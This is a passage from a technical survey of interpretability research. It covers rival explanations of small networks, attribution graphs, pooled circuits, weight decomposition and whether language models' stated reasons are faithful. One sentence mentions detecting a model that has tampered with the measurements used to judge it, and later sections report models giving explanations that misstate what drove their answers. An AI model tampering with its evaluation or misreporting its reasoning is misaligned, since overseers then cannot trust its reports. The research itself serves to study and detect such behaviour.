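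Small errors affect the tests differently too. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the proposed algorithm is the same simulation with less precise numbers. The error at each step is small, but over a long run the two simulations diverge completely, so the algorithm would fail the other tests. An engineer who wants to know how the network works would probably prefer the step-by-step test, while one who wants to predict where the pendulum ends up would need the others.

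Jenner doubts that a hypothesis should always have to pass every test, because stricter tests make an acceptable explanation harder to find, and nobody knows how much the extra strictness helps an explanation hold up on new kinds of input. He thinks the strictness matters most to people who plan to edit activations, since the tests make similar edits.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations of one network can pass the same test. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of equal size and one output, and trained them to compute simple logical functions such as XOR. They searched in two directions:

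- Starting from circuits, they listed the parts of the network that give the right answer on their own. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its units as logic gates that pass the step-by-step check.
- Starting from algorithms, they listed the ways to pair an algorithm's intermediate values with groups of units, and kept those with an IIA of 1.

In a network with three units per hidden layer, trained on XOR, they found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Each had about 536 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, they tried only two and found 159 perfect pairings, including some for each algorithm.

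The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and the median number of pairings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one pairing, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true numbers of circuit readings are higher, since the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

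Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but they are also far larger than the networks tested. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

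In another XOR network of the same size, the researchers used the swap test to look for 56 formulas that compute XOR and could locate only four. The test therefore rejected 52 algorithms that match the network's behaviour perfectly, but it did not narrow the list to one.

The enormous counts of circuit readings also overstate how much the readings disagree, at least in the one case that Méloux and colleagues print in full, a circuit with 24 readings. In one reading, a unit outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1. In another, the same unit copies its first input. These gates differ only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens when the network runs normally. If we count readings as different only when some unit has a different value on some input to the network, the 24 reduce to six. An interchange intervention could create that combination and show which gate describes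 the unit better.

The remaining six differ because some units have more than two levels of activity. One unit's activity is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. The unit computes "not both" if we call every level above the lowest "1", and "neither" if we call only the highest level "1". Both descriptions are true of the unit, which in effect counts zeros, but Méloux and colleagues treat them as incompatible explanations because they assign different algorithms to the same behaviour. Similarly, we can read from the loan network's score both whether it approves an applicant (a score of at least 1) and whether the applicant has all three advantages (a score of 2).

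This doesn't solve the problem, because a single circuit may not be typical. Some of the rival explanations also place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to edit it.

### Looking for the one true explanation

Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they see little reason to dismiss a quite different explanation just because it involves one more unit. They are more hopeful about using the full condition for causal abstraction, requiring researchers to justify each part they leave out, and combining several kinds of evidence.

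The full condition would remove some rivals, such as those with invented mechanisms, but it cannot leave exactly one explanation. Geiger and colleagues show that if an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a network, any valid, coarser abstraction of that algorithm is also valid for the network. Algorithm 1 is a valid abstraction of the loan network, and so is the bare list of eight decisions. These explanations don't compete, because the list summarizes the algorithm.

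Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is one true explanation inside the network for researchers to find. They call it the ur-explanation: the ideal account of the model's behaviour on a set of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. Their case rests on the no-miracles argument, which Putnam made for science. Scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice:

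1. Networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen. This would be a miracle unless their internal structures roughly matched real structures in the world, so there is something inside them to explain.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the representations it names hold up under interventions. This too would be a miracle unless the explanation roughly matched the network's own.

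The first step seems reasonable for networks that generalise, but it gives no support for those that have memorised their answers. The second is a good reason to trust an explanation that has passed demanding tests. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, and neither step shows this, because the argument equally supports any two explanations that pass the same tests.

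However, their standard settles some of the disputes that Méloux and colleagues found, because an explanatorily faithful account has to match the activations themselves. "Not both" and "neither" each give only a range for the three-level unit's activation, while "it counts zeros" gives the exact level on every input and implies both of the others. Requiring more precision can therefore show that two rival explanations both follow from a better one.

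Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts, purposes and need for precision. They claim that good explanations must all fit the same facts about the network's internals, which is much easier to defend than the claim that only one explanation can be correct.

### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting more than one explanation of a network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

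Critics of distributed alignment search warned that swapping values along a rotated axis can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still allow researchers to predict and manipulate the model. According to Méloux and colleagues, the two sides resolved the disagreement once they made clear what they wanted from an explanation.

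For the loan rule, a refused applicant can use either algorithm, because both correctly predict how any change in their circumstances would affect the decision. An engineer who plans to disable h needs algorithm 1, because only it predicts which applicants the network will then refuse. The two explanations are therefore not equally useful to someone who wants to change the network's internals.

Explanations can also look more different than they are. This happened with the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in repeated searches. Some of the thousands of competing explanations for the XOR networks may likewise be partial views of one mechanism, but nobody has sorted them to find out.

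In a later review of Redwood Research's work, Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of the causal scrubbing test, wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that he did not expect interpretability research to manage it. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the test, partly because of its results. Shlegeris suggests judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to judge it. Another researcher replied that the test had worked fairly well on small models. He had applied his own version of it to the explanation of modular addition, which had held up quite well.

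## Combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the model

The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 covers only that prompt. It comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly a model's internal features influenced one another and the output on one input. Each new prompt needs a new graph, and a language model can receive too many different prompts to graph them all. Researchers have therefore tried to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, but this has proved much harder than explaining single inputs.

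### Drawing the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers built these graphs for Haiku and for a small 18-layer model. Single neurons make poor building blocks because many respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. The largest versions have 10 million units, called replacement features, for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. A training penalty keeps nearly all of them inactive, with an average of 88 active per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

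If these features simply take over from the MLP layers, the result is a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore make two further changes for each prompt they study:

1. They add error nodes. An error node holds the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines it as the layer's real output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.
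2. They freeze attention. How much each token position attends to the others stays as it was in the original run, as do the factors that rescale activations between layers.

This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on the prompt. The features also now affect one another in a simple, linear way, so an arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

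where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up the weights along all the direct paths between them. The arrows into a feature sum to its total input, which makes the graph additively complete at every feature. But the error nodes guarantee this however bad the transcoder is, because they supply whatever it missed.

### Scoring the graph

A better question is how much of the graph comes from features and how much from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, which *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) defines. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the input tokens through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on influential ones.

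Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps from a token to the output, and at each step 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because nearly half of the influence starts in error nodes.

On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. An older design, with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are almost equal, but with the older design, nearly two thirds of the influence on the output cannot be traced back to the prompt.

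In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) found a similar gap when they edited single facts in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but kept using the transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by only about 0.06. A high completeness score is therefore weak evidence that the transcoder fits the model. The score also has little to do with circuit completeness, since calculating it does not involve removing anything.

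Even for short prompts, full graphs can have millions of arrows, which is too many to read, so the researchers prune them. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

Neither score falls when a graph leaves out how the model determined where to attend. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

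Even when attention is not the problem, the local replacement model may work differently from the original. The two match on the prompt itself, as a tangent matches a curve at one point, but may respond differently to a change. The researchers tested this by altering activations in both models. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over more layers, which is why the explanation of 36 + 59 needed interventions on Claude itself.

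### Weights that apply to every prompt

Part of each arrow is the same on every prompt. When one feature affects another directly through the residual stream, without attention, the weight between them depends only on how well the first feature's output vector matches the second's input vector. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. A map of all the virtual weights would be a natural starting point for a global explanation.

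These virtual weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if no text activates both. The researchers call this interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Those weights don't affect what the model does on ordinary text.

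To filter them out, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight V by a measure of how active the source i is when the target j is active:

TWERA(i, j) = V(i, j) × E[a(i) a(j)] / E[a(j)]

Here E is the average over a large body of text, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 2 but is never active together with the target. Another has a virtual weight of 0.1, but its activation averages 10 when the target is active. Their TWERA values are 0 and 1, which reverses their ranking by virtual weight.

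With this correction, many more of the games feature's connections made sense, but the weights no longer apply regardless of the input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the dataset. In the loan network, for instance, the guarantor's connection would get a value of zero if no applicant in the data had a guarantor. TWERA also handles suppression badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero even though the suppression works.

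Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they narrowed the scope. They gave Haiku all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were easy to interpret. Features for sums ending in 5, for example, received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". This extends the explanation of 36 + 59 to a class of inputs, but it requires knowing in advance which inputs belong together and being able to list them.

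### Pooling many prompts

Another approach is to explain many prompts separately and keep what the explanations have in common. This works only if the same features recur across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Features also tended to become more specific as the transcoder grew, so a transcoder that imitates the model better can produce graphs that are harder to combine.

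Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this problem for circuits. From each of six tasks, they took 1,000 examples, and for each example they selected the 10% of a model's parts with the highest scores. A task's pooled circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its examples. They did this for five models with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and then ablated the pooled circuits to see on which tasks performance fell.

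| Parts | Share of an example's circuit found in the pooled circuit (median) | Extra loss of accuracy on the circuit's own task, compared with other circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 0.7 points, 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

Pooling single-input explanations made of large parts gives a stable circuit, but the circuit is nearly the same for every task. Ablating an unrelated task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Pooling explanations made of neurons gives a circuit specific to its task, but it leaves out about 96% of what the method found for a typical example. Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons in a test on the model Gemma-2-2B.

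The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. For large parts, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

Palit, Draye and colleagues are more optimistic in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). They use graphs to explain the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. They pooled graphs from 100 prompts for each of four concepts. The graphs differed in detail, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers call these features a shared core.

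However, a shared core may have little to do with the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment was present in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the kind of text. It could therefore appear in nearly every graph without helping to explain why one review counts as positive and another as negative.

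Some researchers sort the prompts into groups before combining the explanations. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) did this for the task in which a model has to work out who received the drink. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped examples from several tasks without giving the program task labels. Every group contained examples from a single task, and many contained only one version of that task. Sorting avoids averaging over different mechanisms, but it produces a separate explanation for each class of prompts, and someone still has to work out how these explanations fit together.

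Others simplify the graphs by pooling information about each feature. Birardi and Paulo gave Gemma-2-2B a handful of related prompts, recorded when each feature was active, and grouped features that behaved alike. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this put 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A graph that people had grouped by hand scored lower, at 0.70 and 0.30, which is not surprising because it used only 21 features.

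Swapping states was the more informative test. The researchers suppressed some or all of the groups for another state, its city and its capital, and activated the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model then answered "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the Dallas groups made by hand. It never did so with random features. A few features that people chose carefully therefore controlled the answer almost as well as several hundred chosen by rule.

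In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling too. They grouped neurons by how similar they were in what activates them and what they promote, averaged over many prompts, and had a language model describe each group. A second model then predicted each group's behaviour from its description. On the state-capital task, the automatic descriptions did as well as human ones for what activates a group and better for what it promotes, where the average correlation was 0.81, against 0.65 for the human descriptions. Friedman and Song released a tool that pools features over rephrasings of the same fact, but did not evaluate it.

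These methods make it faster to find what many graphs share, but they don't ensure that an explanation of one prompt stays true when combined with the explanation of another.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to build that assurance into the method. Their technique, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits the model's own weights into pieces and identifies which pieces are necessary for each input, instead of training a new network to imitate the model's layers.

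A layer's weights form a matrix W, a table of numbers that turns one list of activations into another. The method writes it as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece UVᵀ is about as simple as a matrix can be. It measures how strongly one pattern of activity, V, is present and writes one pattern, U, in proportion. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small. Training also favours pieces that each matter on few inputs, because otherwise a single piece can end up doing two unrelated jobs.

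A separate network then gives each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A piece with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To test this, the method multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1 and compares the model's output probabilities with the original ones. Some of these numbers are random, and others are chosen by an adversary, a search procedure that looks for the combination that changes the output most. Training pushes the importances as low as possible while keeping the changes in output small.

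The pieces that an input doesn't need must be removable in any combination, not only all at once. In the loan network, suppose we treat the constant −1 in h = max(0, A + B − 1) as one piece and the weights into and out of h as another. For the applicant (1,0,0), who has only a high income, removing both pieces leaves the refusal unchanged. But if we remove only the constant, h becomes 1 and the network approves. An explanation of the refusal should therefore include the constant, because it stops a high income from being enough on its own.

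### The lookup table

Without this requirement, a worthless decomposition could get a perfect score. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one. For every input x, invent a piece θₓ, a set of weights chosen so that the network gives the right output for x when θₓ is the only piece present:

f(x | θₓ) = f(x | θ)

θ stands for the model's real weights. Each piece θₓ has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. A final piece equals θ minus the sum of the others and has an importance of 0 on every input.

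The pieces now add up exactly to the model's weights, and for each input, one piece alone reproduces the output. But the decomposition is only a lookup table. We could construct it from a list of inputs and outputs without examining how the model works, and it would not help with an input that was not on the list.

In the loan network, the piece for (1,1,0) could be a weight of 1 from income to h and a weight of 1 from h to the score, with every other weight at zero. It correctly gives this applicant a score of 1. The piece for (1,0,0) could be all zeros, which correctly gives a score of 0. But if both pieces are present, (1,0,0) also gets a score of 1, and the network approves someone it should refuse.

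The stricter requirement rules this out. The first piece supposedly doesn't matter for (1,0,0), so keeping it while removing the rest should make no difference, but doing so changes the decision.

### When two explanations can be true together

Bushnaq and colleagues state what a good decomposition should achieve as a condition on pairs of inputs. Let S₁ be the set of pieces that explains the output for x₁, and S₂ the set that explains the output for x₂. Then the two sets together should work for both inputs:

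f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output for x when only the pieces in S are present, and S₁ ∪ S₂ contains every piece that is in either set.

This follows from the requirement about removal. Any piece in S₂ but not in S₁ doesn't matter for x₁, so we may keep or remove it. One permitted combination keeps all of these pieces and removes everything outside both sets, so the output for x₁ should stay the same. The same reasoning applies to x₂, and we can keep adding inputs until the explanation covers a task and eventually the whole model.

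A sensible way to split the loan network is to put everything to do with h in one piece and the guarantor's connection in the other. This split meets the condition. Only the first piece is needed for the applicant (1,1,0), and only the second for (0,0,1). Together the pieces make up the full network, which gives the correct output for both applicants.

This kind of consistency is stricter than the absence of contradiction. "Approved because of her income" and "refused because he had no advantages that count" do not contradict each other as statements about two applicants, but they cannot both be part of one account of the model, because the mechanism that the first describes would change the second decision.

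### Evidence from a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each token, or about 2% of those in use.

The pieces reproduce the model's performance fairly well in ordinary tests. The original model's loss, its average error in predicting text, was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the researchers removed unneeded pieces by random amounts, and to 2.94 when they removed all of them completely. But the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the pieces identified as necessary leave out a good deal of its ability.

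The adversary changed the output probabilities far more. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Suppose the original model were certain of the next token. In nats, the usual unit, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability of about 44%. At 40.2, the probability would be about three in a billion billion. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore ruins the output completely, and a longer search finds these combinations.

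This doesn't show that explanations of real inputs fail to combine, because the adversary can choose any combination, while the union condition concerns only those formed by joining the explanations of actual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the search towards sums of the pieces that matter for other inputs, which would be a fairer test of the condition. They say it is still unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations.

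They are also unsure how much robustness to require. With too little, explanations of single inputs can't be combined into an account of the model. But complete robustness may be too strict. Circuits that an input does not use still produce a little random noise, and an adversary can choose removals so that the noise adds up and changes the output. A decomposition that most people would call correct could then fail the requirement. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring robustness only to the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model, on the inputs they are likely to use. This seems reasonable for somebody with a definite task, but an explanation that is good enough for one purpose may be unreliable for another.

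### Graphs made from the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs in which the nodes are pieces of the weights. Unlike the transcoder features, these pieces cover the attention layers, including the weights that determine where the model attends. In one example, the model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. When the researchers pruned the graph by removing all unneeded pieces at once, only 14 remained. Two of these are clearly important, since removing both from the full model reduced the probability to 0.046.

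But the 14 pieces fail completely when an adversary can restore some of what the pruning removed. The model also predicts ">" directly after "u", though not after the comma. For that earlier prediction, pruning against an adversary left 162 pieces. The short graph describes the main route fairly well, but Bushnaq and colleagues call it a very incomplete account of the computation.

They consider even their larger graphs incomplete, for a different reason. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one input, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. In the loan network, the graph for (1,1,0) has arrows to h of strength 1 from income, 1 from the record and −1 from the constant. If h did not replace negative values with 0, this graph would be the same, but the network would give (0,0,1) a score of 0 and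 refuse an applicant it now approves. Gradient-based strengths, like gradient-based feature scores, can also be too low when an effect has levelled off, for example when an attention head is already attending almost entirely to one place.

Scores that average over many inputs don't include the rule either. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), for example, ranks connections between two pieces of the weights by how well one's output matches the other's input, multiplied by how much both take part in processing the same text. This ranking helps find likely connections across a whole dataset.

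The researchers did get some practical use out of single pieces. By changing one piece's output, they made the model complete many emoticons as a surprised face. Conventional retraining on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. The researchers also admit they picked a favourable case.

### Explaining the parts so that they make a whole

If a graph of strengths is not enough, we need to know what an explanation of each part has to contain. Gauderis and colleagues answer this with a framework they call compositional interpretability, which separates a model's wiring (its components and how they connect) from what each component computes. In this framework, an explanation has to meet two conditions.

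The first is that the explanation assigned to a component because of its place in the wiring must agree with the explanation of what it computes:

I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

Here ⟦·⟧ maps each component to the function it computes, I_C assigns explanations to functions, and I_S assigns explanations to components. If the loan network had a second unit identical to h, we could not call one "the creditworthiness check" and the other "the fraud check" just because they are in different places.

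This condition is easy to satisfy with empty explanations, because "a mathematical function" is true of every component. The second condition, compositional faithfulness, therefore requires each explanation to be detailed enough for somebody to rebuild the component from it:

d(⟦f⟧, R(I_S(f))) ≤ ε for every component f

R turns the explanation back into a function, d measures how far that function is from the real one, and ε is the largest acceptable error. If the error is zero for every component, connecting the rebuilt components as they are connected in the model must reproduce the whole model.

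For the loan network, we might explain h as "income is high and the record is clean" and the output unit as "h is on or there is a guarantor". Rebuilding both and connecting them gives (A and B) or C, which matches the network's decision for all eight applicants. The explanation is therefore exact if d compares decisions, but not if d compares scores, because it gives (1,1,1) a value of 1 and the network's score is 2.

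A tolerance above zero weakens the guarantee, because small errors can grow as they pass through the model. A tolerance that looks strict for each component can therefore be far too loose for the whole model. If each component can at most double a difference in its input, then ten components in a row, each with an error of up to ε, can produce a total error of 1,023ε. The transcoders show that this matters in practice. For the 18-layer model, the average reconstruction error per layer was about 11.5%, yet the replacement model agreed with the original on only half of the test prompts.

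Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations usually leave some components unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues' work does too, even though their pieces and the remainder account for every number in the matrices they split. Most of the pieces they examined have a recognisable role, but they have only begun to study how the pieces interact in the MLP neurons, which apply a nonlinear function to the combined input. Early results suggest that these interactions may be simpler than they could have been, though the researchers consider this far from conclusive.

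## Whether a model's stated reasons are consistent

Explanations in ordinary language can clash more openly than attribution graphs, because one sentence can flatly deny another. Suppose the lender adds a language model that writes each applicant a reason for the decision. We can make three separate demands of these reasons:

- An explanation should not contradict itself, as "we approved you because of your guarantor, and you have no guarantor" does.
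- Explanations of related cases should agree. The model should not tell one applicant that guarantors count and tell the next that they never do.
- A stated reason should predict what the network does when the facts change.

A model's stated reasons can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose it attributes every approval to a guarantor and every refusal to the lack of one. No two of its explanations conflict, and the reason fits four of the five kinds of applicant that the network approves. But a (1,1,1) applicant who is told "because of the guarantor" would expect to be refused without one, and the network also approves (1,1,0). That approval goes through h, which the model's explanations never mention.

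### Searching for contradictions

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in a model that compares two sentences. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model wrote an explanation and then decided whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The search had three steps:

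1. Turn one of the model's explanations into a conflicting one, by deleting "not" or by switching to a different sentence pattern. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. Keep the premise, and use a second network, trained to work backwards from explanations, to propose a hypothesis that might produce the conflicting explanation.
3. Give the model this new hypothesis and check whether it writes exactly that explanation.

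The search started from 9,824 test cases and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5% of the test set. In one pair, the model wrote that snowboarding is done outside and then, about the same snowboarder, that it is not. It also wrote "Two women and a man are three women", which contradicts itself.

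These figures do not measure how often the model contradicted itself in ordinary use. The search was designed to find contradictions, and three attempts to find them by hand turned up none. But the search counted only exact matches, so it missed any contradiction that the model worded differently.

A contradiction between two explanations also doesn't show what caused it. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about one picture. It answers that there is an animal because there is a dog, but that there is no husky because there is no dog. The model may have recognised the dog when answering the first question and missed it when answering the second. Both explanations would then describe its processing correctly, and the error would be in how it recognises dogs.

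### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Whether a model's reasons predict its behaviour is easier to measure. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to altered questions. GPT-4, for instance, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and gave as its reason that people in a Muslim-majority country seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

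For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions for which it implied none and calculated the precision on the rest:

precision = (questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer) / (questions with an implied answer)

On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, precision ranged from 85% to 93%, with GPT-4 used in place of the human judges. To check the measure, the researchers made models defend the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

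People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility were almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.02). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to make those explanations more predictive.

Precision gives an explanation credit for predictions that the reader could have made without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* corrects for this with the normalised simulatability gain:

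NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the NSG is 0.25. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In a typical pair, two patients differ in one or two facts, and the model predicts whether each has heart disease. Five other language models served as the observers.

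Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers contain information that other models' explanations lack.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A preference for saving women would explain both choices, but GPT-5.2 had not mentioned one.

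Whether a model writes its reasons before or after answering may also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open models answer questions about a passage, and asked GPT-5 mini to predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations it wrote afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two.

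Much of the advantage in Hong and Roth's experiment comes from information about the passage rather than the model. Llama 3's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points, but it also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by 18 points on average. One helpful detail in the reasoning, for example, was that the passage never mentions the office that a question asks about. An explanation can therefore score high on this test largely by being informative about the task and only partly about the model.

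All of these tests use questions chosen in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find its causes. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

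Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The trained models improved even on prompts from sources outside their training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results, which is unfortunate because only an open-ended explanation can identify a cause that nobody thought to ask about.

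### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A typical test inserts a word into the input and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation omits the word. Such a test compares the model's outputs with each other without examining how the model produced them.

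Their central point is that a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate routes that happen to agree. For example, the second network for the loan rule, described in the previous sections, computes "A or C" and "B or C" but never "A and B". If we attach a program that writes reasons from the rule "(A and B) or C", its explanations never conflict and they predict all eight decisions, but they include the step "A and B", which this network does not perform. In the terms used here, the explanations have behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness.

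Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely between tests. For one version of Llama 2 on one task, the share of explanations counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2 scored 0% on some tests and 100% on others because its answers hardly change when the text is edited. It always fails a test that requires the answer to change when someone corrupts the model's reasoning, and always passes one that requires the answer to stay the same after a paraphrase.

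Their own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require editing the input. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation drew on the input in the same proportions. They concede that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, though it comes closer to the model's workings. It also has the problems of Shapley values, including their dependence on a baseline.

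Their argument about what the tests can establish seems right. They also claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, which is harder to accept when self-consistency means that explanations agree with each other. If a model actually recognises a dog on one occasion and misses it on the next, faithful explanations of the two answers have to disagree.

### Whether the cause reaches the explanation

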